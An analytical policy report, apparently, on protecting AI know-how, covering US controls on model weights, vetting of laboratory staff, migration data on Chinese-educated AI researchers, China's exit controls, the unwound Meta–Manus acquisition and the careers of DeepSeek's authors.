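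BIS formally removed 4E091 in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule tightened the controls on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Putting chips first makes some sense, since training recipes and stolen weights are useless without them.

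Since its removal, no entry on the list names AI model weights. Companies whose weights are stolen can still rely on trade-secret law, and the Commerce Department can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds under its temporary category for emerging technologies. Laboratories would then know before a release which models need a licence, whereas now they find out from a letter.

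### Banning foreign staff or vetting them

Before the June order to Anthropic, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, according to the technology news site The Information. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI security that President Trump signed on 2 June. The letter to Anthropic ten days later had much the same effect at that company as such a ban would have had, and it revived the industry's worries.

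Between the two, the government took a gentler approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, but that help is not guaranteed, since agencies may choose other kinds and companies may decline. The memorandum also sets no standard for who should pass the vetting.

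Khawam and Schnabel propose that laboratories adapt the US government's practice of grading jobs by the damage the holder could do and investigating people accordingly. A laboratory would grade access instead of jobs.

| What the employee can reach | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Nothing especially sensitive, which is true of most staff | Check of immigration status and official watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of what they could contribute to cyberattacks or weapons | Review of the person's foreign contacts |
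| Raw weights, or the power to switch off a model's safeguards | Detailed questionnaire and continuous checks, on the lines of a security clearance |

The proposal's middle level draws on the American rules on arms exports. Those rules do not exclude people for their nationality alone, and in some cases they allow a company to look at "substantive contacts" instead. Regular travel to certain countries would count, and so would business ties or continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens. The laboratory would apply for a licence only in the few cases where a job involves controlled material.

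California law is an obstacle to the plan, since most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in the state. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell the person what the inquiry covers, obtain written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies cannot sensibly show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedures for a narrow set of jobs.

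### Objections to vetting

Supporters of a ban can reply that vetting catches only what is visible at the time. A researcher may be loyal when hired and come under pressure years later, perhaps through relatives in China. A ban also spares companies a judgement they are badly placed to make. American law already has something close to a ban for arms-related work, since the arms-export rules have a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel accept that laboratories may have to keep those employees out of some weapons tests, so their dispute with supporters of a ban is partly about how much work it should cover.

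A check when Google hired Ding would have come about two years before his first known approaches to Chinese companies. A ban on foreign persons would not have covered him when he copied the files. Continuous checks might have picked up his long stay in China in the winter of 2022, but only if Google had applied them to permanent residents too. A laboratory worried about people like Ding would have to vet staff based on their access, regardless of immigration status, which would mean checking American citizens as well.

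The three levels of access also leave out much of the most important know-how. They work well for weights and dangerous answers, which a company can lock away, but less well for a training recipe. A researcher who knows why last year's largest run failed may need no access to the weights and may face only the lightest check.

Those who fear discrimination object for a different reason. Khawam and Schnabel want conduct and contacts to decide each case, but the arms-export test counts contact with Chinese citizens, among other things, against people. Read literally, that would include a weekly call to one's parents in Shanghai. Chinese-born staff would therefore face closer review than colleagues who do the same job and have behaved the same way, even though nobody had excluded them by nationality. They have reason to expect this, because Asian researchers received a disproportionate share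 of the allegations in the NIH inquiries.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to correct. When NIH confused Li Wang with someone of the same name, her university could point out the mistake. If an engineer lost access to a model because of a government recommendation that neither the engineer nor the employer could read, they could not find such an error. If the government helps laboratories with vetting, it could reduce this risk by letting staff see at least the factual part of their file and reply to it. Funding agencies must similarly let accused scientists respond, where practicable, before cutting a grant.

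## International hiring by AI laboratories and proposals to exclude by nationality

The choice between vetting foreign staff and excluding them depends partly on how many there are and how many return home. A ban on Chinese nationals would do little harm to American laboratories if they employed few of them, and it would protect little know-how if hardly any of them went home.

### Where leading AI researchers come from

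Frontier laboratories do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so analysts count people who write scientific papers instead. The best-known count is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the American think tank MacroPolo began with NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference. It recorded where authors worked and where they earned their first degrees, a rough guide to nationality.

After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued its series in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), which covers 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Earlier editions used much smaller samples.

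| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Authors in the United States who are Chinese-educated | 27% | 38% | About 42% |

"Chinese-educated" means having a first degree from China. The 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which uses the first edition's data. It gives slightly different workplace shares for 2022, with 42 per cent in the United States and 28 per cent in China. The 38 per cent in the last row comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and the Carnegie Endowment reports a rise of four points since then.

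In 2025, about one author in seven was a Chinese-educated researcher working in the United States (the product of the second and last rows). The proportion was almost the same in 2019, at 100 out of 675, so the number of these researchers in America has grown roughly in line with the conference. China gained ground because many more Chinese-educated authors now work there, having either stayed or returned.

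By contrast, an analysis by The Economist found that 51 per cent of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had started out in China, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of Ma's article for The Washington Post.

Data on conference authors are also an imperfect guide to who works at frontier laboratories, which keep much of their research secret. The few figures for particular teams vary widely. A leaked list suggested that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, while The Economist found that 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

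CSET's *Voices of Innovation* used papers from 2010 to 2021 to identify 217 leading researchers in the United States, combining the 100 most published, the 100 most cited and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines output and citations. Seventy per cent had been born or educated abroad, including 50 from China and 14 from India. Most were late in their careers or retired, and about three-quarters had worked mainly at universities, so the list better represents the people who built the field than those now training the largest models.

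### What the 30-to-1 ratio counts

In October 2026 several newspapers reported that Chinese AI researchers were still moving almost entirely in one direction, from China to the United States. According to The Straits Times, for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made what IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) called "the reverse move from the United States to China".

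Ma and Yang's study compares the number of NeurIPS 2025 authors with a first degree from China who were working in the United States with the number who had a first degree from the United States and were working in China. The first group was about 30 times as large as the second, down from 46 times in 2022. This ratio does not count moves between the two countries.

The ratio therefore leaves out returnees, the people American officials worry about most. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot earned his first degree at Tsinghua University before his American doctorate. Under this method he counts as a Chinese-educated researcher working in China, just like a classmate who never left. If a hundred such people returned next year, the first group would shrink but the second would not grow.

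The 30-to-1 ratio also reflects the larger number of Chinese-educated authors. Applying the study's percentages to its sample gives roughly 5,900 of them, of whom about 1,500, or a quarter, worked in the United States. There were about 1,300 American-educated authors, and the ratio implies that around 50 of them, or 4 per cent, worked in China. A Chinese-educated author was thus six or seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-educated author was to work in China.

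Measuring return migration requires following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-educated authors in the 2019 sample who were then working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese institutions and 3 had gone elsewhere. An older CSET estimate is similar, with 91 per cent of Chinese students who earned American AI doctorates still in the United States five years later. Both figures describe people who arrived years ago, and experts cited by IANS warn that the effects of recent visa limits and research cuts may not yet be visible.

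### Lawful moves to Chinese companies

Wu Yonghui's move from Google DeepMind to ByteDance and Yao Shunyu's from OpenAI to Tencent were ordinary job changes. American law did not require either man to ask permission, and its other rules would have affected such a move only slightly.

| Rule | Effect on a researcher who resigns to join a Chinese company |
|---|---|
| Ban on malign talent programmes | None, unless the researcher still works on a federally funded project |
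| Non-compete clauses | Generally unenforceable in California |
| Trade-secret law | Forbids taking files, or using secrets from memory |
| Export licensing | Requires a licence to take controlled technology to China, but the control list does not name training recipes |
| Immigration law | No permission needed to leave |

Lawful departures are few compared with the number of researchers who stay. If the sample represents the whole conference, about 3,700 NeurIPS 2025 authors were educated in China and working in the United States. Recruiters counted about thirty senior researchers moving to China in a year, which is less than 1 per cent of that number. The two groups do not match exactly, and the count probably misses people who left without announcing it.

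The seniority of those who leave matters more than their number. Of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's study who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. The movement is larger outside AI. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that thousands of Chinese researchers are leaving because of American scrutiny and China's larger research budgets.

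People also bring know-how to America. He Kaiming and his co-authors were working at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing when they wrote their paper on residual networks, a design that nearly all generative AI models now use. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

### Visa limits since 2025

So far, the United States has done more to make entry harder for foreigners of any nationality than to exclude Chinese researchers in particular. The main exception is President Trump's proclamation suspending entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from June 2020. Ma was still asking the government to withdraw it in November 2026.

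The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign professional for several years. Employers file hundreds of thousands of registrations a year for 85,000 new visas, and the government has chosen among them by lottery. Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, described how the administration had begun to change this system and others:

| Measure | How it works | Status in November 2025 |
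|---|---|---|
| H-1B fee | $100,000 for a petition | Adopted, but facing legal challenges |
| H-1B selection by wage | Better odds for jobs paid well by the standards of their occupation | Proposed |
| Four-year limit on student stays | Students who need longer must apply for an extension | Proposed |
| Gold Card | $1 million, plus a $15,000 processing fee, for faster approval of permanent residence | Programme created, details still changing |

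These measures do not select for AI skills. Under the wage rule, an event planner who earned more than most others in that job could have better odds than a young AI engineer with a higher salary. The fee is trivial for a company that pays a star researcher tens of millions of dollars, but not for a start-up hiring a recent graduate. A Chinese researcher who bought a Gold Card might still wait years for permanent residence, because the law limits how many people from each country can receive it each year.

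The four-year limit on students could do the most harm, since doctorates usually take longer than that. In a survey of international students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay in America, 18 per cent said they would definitely not have come under such a rule, and another 31 per cent probably would not have. Answers to a hypothetical question probably overstate how many would stay away. A student who came anyway and failed to get an extension would have to leave with several years of American training.

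The Carnegie Endowment suggests that more Chinese researchers now stay in China because of tighter visa rules and more jobs in China's AI industry, though its data cannot separate the two effects. Visa limits mostly affect people who have not yet learned much that a laboratory would want to keep secret. Li Yaqi told CNA that elite researchers and founders may still have the networks and money to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs become less mobile.

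### Proposals to bar Chinese nationals

In January 2026 eleven senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright asking him to ban all Chinese citizens from working in the department's 17 national laboratories, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. The department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals to work there in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents. The senators feared that this access would undermine the Genesis Mission, a government drive to speed up AI development that officials compare to the Manhattan Project.

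In their letter, the senators rejected vetting as an alternative, arguing that Chinese law obliges every citizen to support the state's intelligence work and that Beijing intimidates people abroad. They also doubted that the department could properly examine so many applicants, especially because China was concealing more of their links to the Communist Party.

They cited a December 2025 House investigation that found more than 4,000 papers co-written with Chinese institutions and about 2,000 Chinese citizens working in the laboratories by 2025. The two headcounts need not conflict, since one counts approvals over a year and the other counts people at work. The papers are weaker evidence of harm because anyone can read a published paper, though the researchers may also have shared unpublished information.

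The companies that train the largest American models are not national laboratories, so the ban would leave most frontier AI research alone.

Two other proposals would have affected those companies more directly. One was the bar on foreign employees that officials dropped from the June 2026 executive order. The other came in October 2026, when Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger limits on AI, published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

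The senators' letter and the group's platform were requests and did not themselves change any rules. The government did adopt the 2020 entry ban and the H-1B fee, and it briefly required Anthropic to get licences for its foreign staff.

### What a hiring ban would gain and lose

As a rough calculation, suppose that a ban kept 100 Chinese-educated researchers out of American laboratories, and that they would otherwise have behaved like the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed. Over six years, 87 would have stayed, ten would have gone to China and three would have gone elsewhere. If those 13 left halfway through on average, the group would have done 561 researcher-years of work in American laboratories (87 people for six years and 13 for three).

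If the laboratories could replace half of that work with equally good people, they would lose about 280 researcher-years under the ban. If a quarter of the excluded researchers joined Chinese AI laboratories instead and worked there for all six years, China would gain 150 researcher-years. Counting a researcher-year gained by a Chinese laboratory the same as one lost by an American laboratory, the total loss from the ban is about 430 researcher-years.

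The ban would stop ten people from carrying American know-how to China. It would be justified only if each of them were worth at least 43 researcher-years to a Chinese employer, counting both their work and what they knew. At a laboratory with 200 researchers, each returnee would have to save the whole laboratory about two and a half months.

| Assumptions | Researcher-years each returnee must be worth | Time saved for a 200-person laboratory |
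|---|---|---|
| As above | 43 | 2.6 months |
| No replacements found | 71 | 4.3 months |
| 90% replaced | 21 | 1.2 months |
| 90% replaced, nobody joins a Chinese laboratory | 6 | 10 days |
| Half join Chinese laboratories | 58 | 3.5 months |
| 30 of the 100 would have returned, not 10 | 13 | 3 to 4 weeks |

These assumptions change the threshold considerably, but the value of what a returnee knows varies far more. A returnee might save the new employer many months by explaining why a year of expensive experiments failed, but would save it almost no time by bringing a method that appears in a paper the following week. Researchers have not measured this value, which determines the result. The best clue would be how long particular training methods stay valuable, which only the laboratories using them can estimate.

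The estimate may be too high, because ten returnees from the same few companies would know many of the same things, and the tenth would add much less than the first. To reach the total of 430 researcher-years, ten who joined a single laboratory would have to save it more than two years of work out of six, which seems unlikely. But Chinese laboratories often publish their methods, so one returnee's knowledge could eventually save time at several of them.

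The calculation applies to people laboratories have not yet hired. Dismissing current employees would be worse, because they would keep what they had learned. If more than ten of a hundred dismissed researchers went to China, more people would take American know-how there than would have done so in six years without the ban, and they would go sooner. Some of the biologists whom NIH barred from its grants went to Chinese universities.

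### The arguments behind the numbers

Supporters of a ban can object that averages obscure the most important cases. The ten researchers who left included Yang, whose company has raised more than a billion dollars and makes the Kimi models that American start-ups now build on. If his American training was essential to that success, he alone might have been worth more than 430 researcher-years, and keeping him out would have offset all the ban's losses. Hoover Institution researchers found a similar pattern at DeepSeek, where most authors who had trained in the United States returned home. That figure overstates the general rate of return, however, because people who stayed in America mostly do not write papers for a Chinese company.

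The objection is also weak in practice, because no visa officer could have known that Yang would found Moonshot, and excluding him would have meant excluding all Chinese students. He might have built the company even without studying abroad, since more than half of DeepSeek's authors have never held a post outside China.

The senators' argument about coercion is harder to answer, because no check of past conduct can rule out coercion and a laboratory may lose its most important secrets through a mistake. *America’s AI boom comes with a national security question*, an opinion piece in Splice Today, adds that frontier AI work has no equivalent of a security clearance, and that China would never let an American lead model training at one of its top laboratories. The comparison is fair, but copying China's restriction makes sense only if America gains as little from Chinese researchers as China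 would from Americans. America clearly gains much more, since around 42 per cent of the NeurIPS authors working there were educated in China.

Opponents of a ban point to that dependence. Kraus argues that talented Chinese researchers will exist whatever America does, and that policy can only influence where they work. Six of the eight people who introduced the transformer were born outside the United States. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, Simon (2026) accepts that limiting access may weaken China but argues that it would weaken America's research system more. Chinese enrolment in American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019. A ban that kept students away would exclude future laboratory staff as well as those who would later return to China.

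Kraus also points out that China is close behind, which limits what it can gain from copying. This is the weakest part of the case, because leaks may be one reason China is so close. The point also does not apply to methods that American laboratories have yet to invent.

Both sides could agree on a narrower limit. Most of the loss in the calculation comes from excluding people who would have stayed, and most of the possible benefit comes from excluding the few who know how a whole training run fits together. A laboratory could restrict that knowledge to a small group, chosen for their conduct and their need to know it, and let everyone else go on working. It would lose less research than under a ban and be better protected against an American who left for a Chinese company, whom a rule based on nationality would not cover.

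## China's restrictions on its own AI researchers leaving

China's government worries that its AI researchers will emigrate or give away know-how on trips abroad. Since early 2025 it has reportedly gone from advising leading AI specialists against visiting the United States to making some of them ask permission for any foreign trip. Most public information about these controls comes from journalists' unnamed sources. The official documents are a regulation on exit bans, which is narrower than the reported controls, and a one-sentence order that undid Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

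### From advice to permission

China has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, which often hold their senior managers' passports. Controls on staff at private companies are less common.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States or its allies unless they had to. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, summarised the report for Reuters. Those who travelled had to tell the authorities beforehand and, on returning, describe what they had done and whom they had met. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that another government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip, which the Journal compared to Canada's detention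 of a Huawei executive at Washington's request. Because of the fear of detention, China might discourage some of these trips even if its companies had no secrets to lose.

In March 2025 insiders reported that DeepSeek employees who worked on AI models had to hand in their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Officials in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, were also screening investors who wanted to meet its managers.

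Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Chinese government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign trips by certain people doing advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). The agencies had informed founders, researchers and executives, whom they reportedly chose for the importance of their work to the country and not just for their rank or employer. Previously, some engineers had only had to report their trips.

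In late September, a second Bloomberg story, published in The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips. Relatives who stay behind give a travelling executive a strong reason to come back.

These accounts are plausible, but they rest on few sources. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Later articles, such as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, repeat Bloomberg's reporting without confirming it. Bloomberg could not establish which jobs or levels of seniority the restrictions covered. Some websites give exact thresholds, but no official text contains any.

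| Date | Measure | People affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Advice against visiting the US and its allies; duty to report trips | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | Surrender of passports | DeepSeek staff who work on models | Unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Ban on leaving China | Two Manus co-founders | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | Approval needed for foreign trips | Selected AI specialists at private companies | Unnamed sources |
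| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | Any Chinese citizen who breaks them | Published regulation |
| Late September 2026 | Approval needed for foreign trips | Some executives' spouses and children | Unnamed sources |

### What the exit regulation provides

The government published the regulation, State Council Order 841, on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Much of it concerns safety warnings for tourists, false visa applications and agencies that help people with travel paperwork. The government's English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), left out the clause on technology, but the state newspaper China Daily included it in its summary.

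That clause is in Article 4. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a translation of the first articles, gives three grounds on which the authorities may bar a Chinese citizen from leaving:

| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years |
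| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years |
| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit given |

Article 4 does not mention AI, particular companies or seniority. It applies to citizens who have broken a rule and does not cover their relatives. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities are not allowed to bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer, and that the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear legal basis for an exit ban whenever someone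 may threaten national security, even without an export violation.

The wording favours Song and Guan because the technology clause begins with a violation, though its reference to "other regulations" leaves room for argument. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because the parent law, in force since 2013, already lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests.

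The approvals that Bloomberg described in May therefore need some other basis. The technology clause did not yet exist, and the agencies reportedly chose people for the importance of their work, with no suggestion that they had broken a rule. For public officials, Song and Guan distinguish between an employer's own approval procedure and a formal ban that border officers enforce. If approvals for AI staff work like the first, an engineer who left without asking might get through the airport but face consequences at work. No published rule specifies which kind of approval applies to AI staff.

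People under a formal ban should receive written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and how to challenge it, but Article 6 lets officials withhold the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. They could use that exception often, because the technology clause is about security. Some people may therefore learn of a ban only at the border, where officers tell them no more than what is in the deciding authority's notice.

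The number of people who could break the rules depends partly on which technologies China controls. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), a translation of an official list, has a part for technologies whose export is banned and a much longer part for those whose export is restricted. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether a conversation, remote access or cloud storage could transfer controlled technology. They also recommend checks before key technical staff travel, and a legal review when a core team relocates or an employee leaves for a foreign competitor. Companies that follow this advice will end up restricting travel themselves, even without an official ban.

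American export law also covers conversations. *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (National Law Review, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, contrasts the American focus on transfers of technology with China's willingness to stop people from travelling. An American licensing decision can deny a Chinese engineer access to a chip design without preventing the engineer from returning to China.

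### The sale and return of Manus

The Manus case began before the regulation existed. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports on its own. The company moved to Singapore that June, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026). It laid off staff in China, kept its core technical team and stopped operating in the country.

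Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. Meta did not disclose the price, but Fortune (2025) reported that the Wall Street Journal had put it at more than $2 billion. Meta planned to use Manus's agents in its consumer and business products, including the Meta AI assistant.

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus broke rules on foreign investment, technology transfer or export controls, and Meta replied in March that the deal complied with the law, according to Quartz (2026). That month officials called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing. The two co-founders then could not leave China, according to people who spoke to Reuters.

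On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, told the parties to Meta's acquisition of Manus to "withdraw the acquisition transaction" (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). In its one-sentence order, the commission gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. It acted under measures for reviewing the security of foreign investment that took effect in 2021. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, wrote in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector.

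Manus remained subject to Chinese review after it moved to Singapore. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the commission referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, apparently to show that it was looking past the foreign company to the Chinese business behind it. The firm warns that a company may remain subject to Chinese review if its core technology, founders or research facilities came from mainland China or still have links there.

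The travel ban probably helped to enforce the order. Meta is American and Manus was in Singapore, but Manus's chief executive was in China and could not leave. In August, the same week Manus announced its separation from Meta, the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the ban. now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* reported that Xiao had told staff he would soon be back in Singapore. Both men appeared at a product launch there in September. They knew at least as much about Manus's technology then as they had in March, so the ban seems to have been a way to get the sale reversed rather than to keep their knowledge inside China.

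Tencent and other former shareholders bought Manus back from Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). They reportedly planned to pay at least as much as Meta had, with Tencent as the largest shareholder but not in control. Manus formally became independent again on 1 September, with its founders in charge. In October it raised more than $500 million, mostly from investors with Chinese roots, and earlier press reports had valued it at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026).

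### What Meta had already received

Meta had owned Manus for four months by the time of the order. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Meta had described the two teams as already "deeply integrated". Work at Meta's Singapore office continued while the founders were stuck in China, and the separation took another four months after the order.

Meta could return the company itself, but some customer data had to be deleted. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus announced that it would delete what certain users had generated since the day of the sale, to comply with rules in places it did not name. Users could save a copy first and restore it later.

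Meta could not return what its engineers had learned by working with Manus's engineers. It has since released a personal agent called Muse, which Boursorama compares with Cue, an app that Manus launched in September. The resemblance is weak evidence that Meta used this knowledge, because many companies were building agents by then. The know-how at risk was mainly about building agents, which run on top of a large model. Manus is cooperating with domestic model developers on its planned Chinese products, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (2026). Meta therefore probably learned little from the sale about how Chinese laboratories train their best models.

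Some know-how may have moved in the other direction, from Meta to China. Manus's staff spent up to eight months as part of Meta before China forced Meta to give up the company, which now has Tencent as a shareholder and is hiring a team to build products for China. There is no public evidence of what the staff learned at Meta, and the two founders spent much of that time in Beijing.

### Effects on staying, returning and leaving

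The main advantage of exit controls is that they can stop a lawful resignation. Google could not prevent Wu Yonghui from joining ByteDance, but an engineer on China's list reportedly cannot move the other way without permission. Researchers have a financial reason to move, since Meta has offered some of them bonuses of $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, in *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, that salaries like those of sports stars made China's protections unsurprising.

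The authorities have published no count of refused trips, so the only direct evidence comes from individual cases. The Wall Street Journal reported that the founder of a major Chinese AI start-up cancelled a visit to the United States in 2024 on Beijing's instructions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, although he may have had other reasons. Neither case shows that the trip would have leaked secrets. A researcher kept at home may also be able to work remotely for a foreign employer.

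The controls may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, despite the large sums Beijing is offering them. Walsh joked that such returns might now be "one way journeys". It is too early to test whether the controls have this effect, because the available counts of returnees mostly reflect decisions people made before the approval requirement became known.

Nationality law could affect who is willing to go back. Article 4 applies to Chinese citizens, including those with American green cards. Researchers who become American citizens automatically lose Chinese nationality, so the clause no longer covers them, although China can stop foreigners from leaving for other reasons, such as being criminal suspects. Researchers in the United States who worry about being stopped from leaving China therefore have a reason to become American citizens before taking a job there.

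Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions might leave earlier in their careers, before anyone puts them on a list. Manus is not evidence of this, since it moved a year before the reported approval requirement. Founders could draw different lessons from what happened to it. If O'Melveny is right, moving abroad protects a company only when its founders leave before building anything important in China. But Manus was reportedly worth twice as much after the sale collapsed, so its founders may not regret losing their American buyer.

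The restrictions may also make it harder for Chinese companies to keep staff. These companies already compete fiercely for AI researchers. Semafor reports that ByteDance has offered its AI team special stock options and that a robotics start-up has advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist. If agencies decide whom to restrict by the importance of their work, an engineer promoted to a central project could lose the freedom to travel. Some may prefer a less important job, though there is no evidence yet that anyone has made this choice.

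The most important effect of the restrictions could be the loss of contact with foreign researchers. Visits can transfer a great deal of know-how, as they did with the TEA laser, and visiting speakers can learn from their hosts. Travellers who must report whom they met have a reason to meet fewer people, and foreign colleagues may become wary of them. Chinese laboratories are close behind the American leaders but still have much to learn from them, so a travel ban could stop more know-how from entering China than from leaving it. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University thinks China is also protecting strengths it already has. The controls make more sense in fields where Chinese companies lead.

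People the rules do not cover may also change their plans. A Beijing resident quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September. American scientists reacted similarly to the China Initiative. Publishing the criteria for travel approval would reduce the fear, but would also help engineers stay off the list.

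### Could open societies copy the controls?

The right to leave a country, often cited as the reason democracies cannot respond in kind, has exceptions. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed, protects everyone's freedom to leave any country but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for national security, among other purposes. A narrow statute might meet that standard, but an unpublished list would be hard to reconcile with it.

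Taiwan, for example, requires approval for some travel to China. Its legislature passed the rule openly, and the rule applies only to China and to publicly funded work. Americans with security clearances also have to report foreign trips, but they accept this duty when they take the job and can end it by leaving.

The practical objection is stronger for the United States than for Taiwan. American laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers, many of whom would hesitate to take a job if the government could later stop them from going home. China recruits mainly its own citizens, so its controls deter fewer potential hires, except among those it is trying to bring back from abroad.

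A democracy could still ask the few people who understand a whole training run to accept a waiting period before they work for a laboratory in a rival country. It would have to compensate them and, in the United States, override California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses. The period would also have to last until their knowledge loses its value, which may take only a few months for many training methods.

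## DeepSeek and the role of open publication

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model developers reportedly had to hand in their passports, is a good test of how much know-how spreads only through people. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1, although most of the company's researchers had apparently never worked or studied abroad. It also published its methods in detail and cited the earlier papers it drew on, so outsiders can check which ideas were already public.

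### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people credited in five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and February 2025. They used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications that records authors' institutions over time. In June 2026 they extended the work to seven papers in an update for the Hoover Institution.

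| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 people with American experience had spent just one year in the United States. Nine had spent five years or more, and only three of those were still at American institutions. In the update, about 70 per cent of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to remain there.

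Zegart and Johnston call this a one-way transfer of knowledge to China. Their affiliation data support a weaker claim, because they show where researchers worked but not what they learned there or whether it was useful at DeepSeek.

The data also seem to mix up people who share a name. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. DeepSeek credits Peiyi Wang as one of the two main creators of R1-Zero, the experimental model that led to R1, and names Wang as a current member of its team. But the study lists Wang as having moved to the United States and stayed there.

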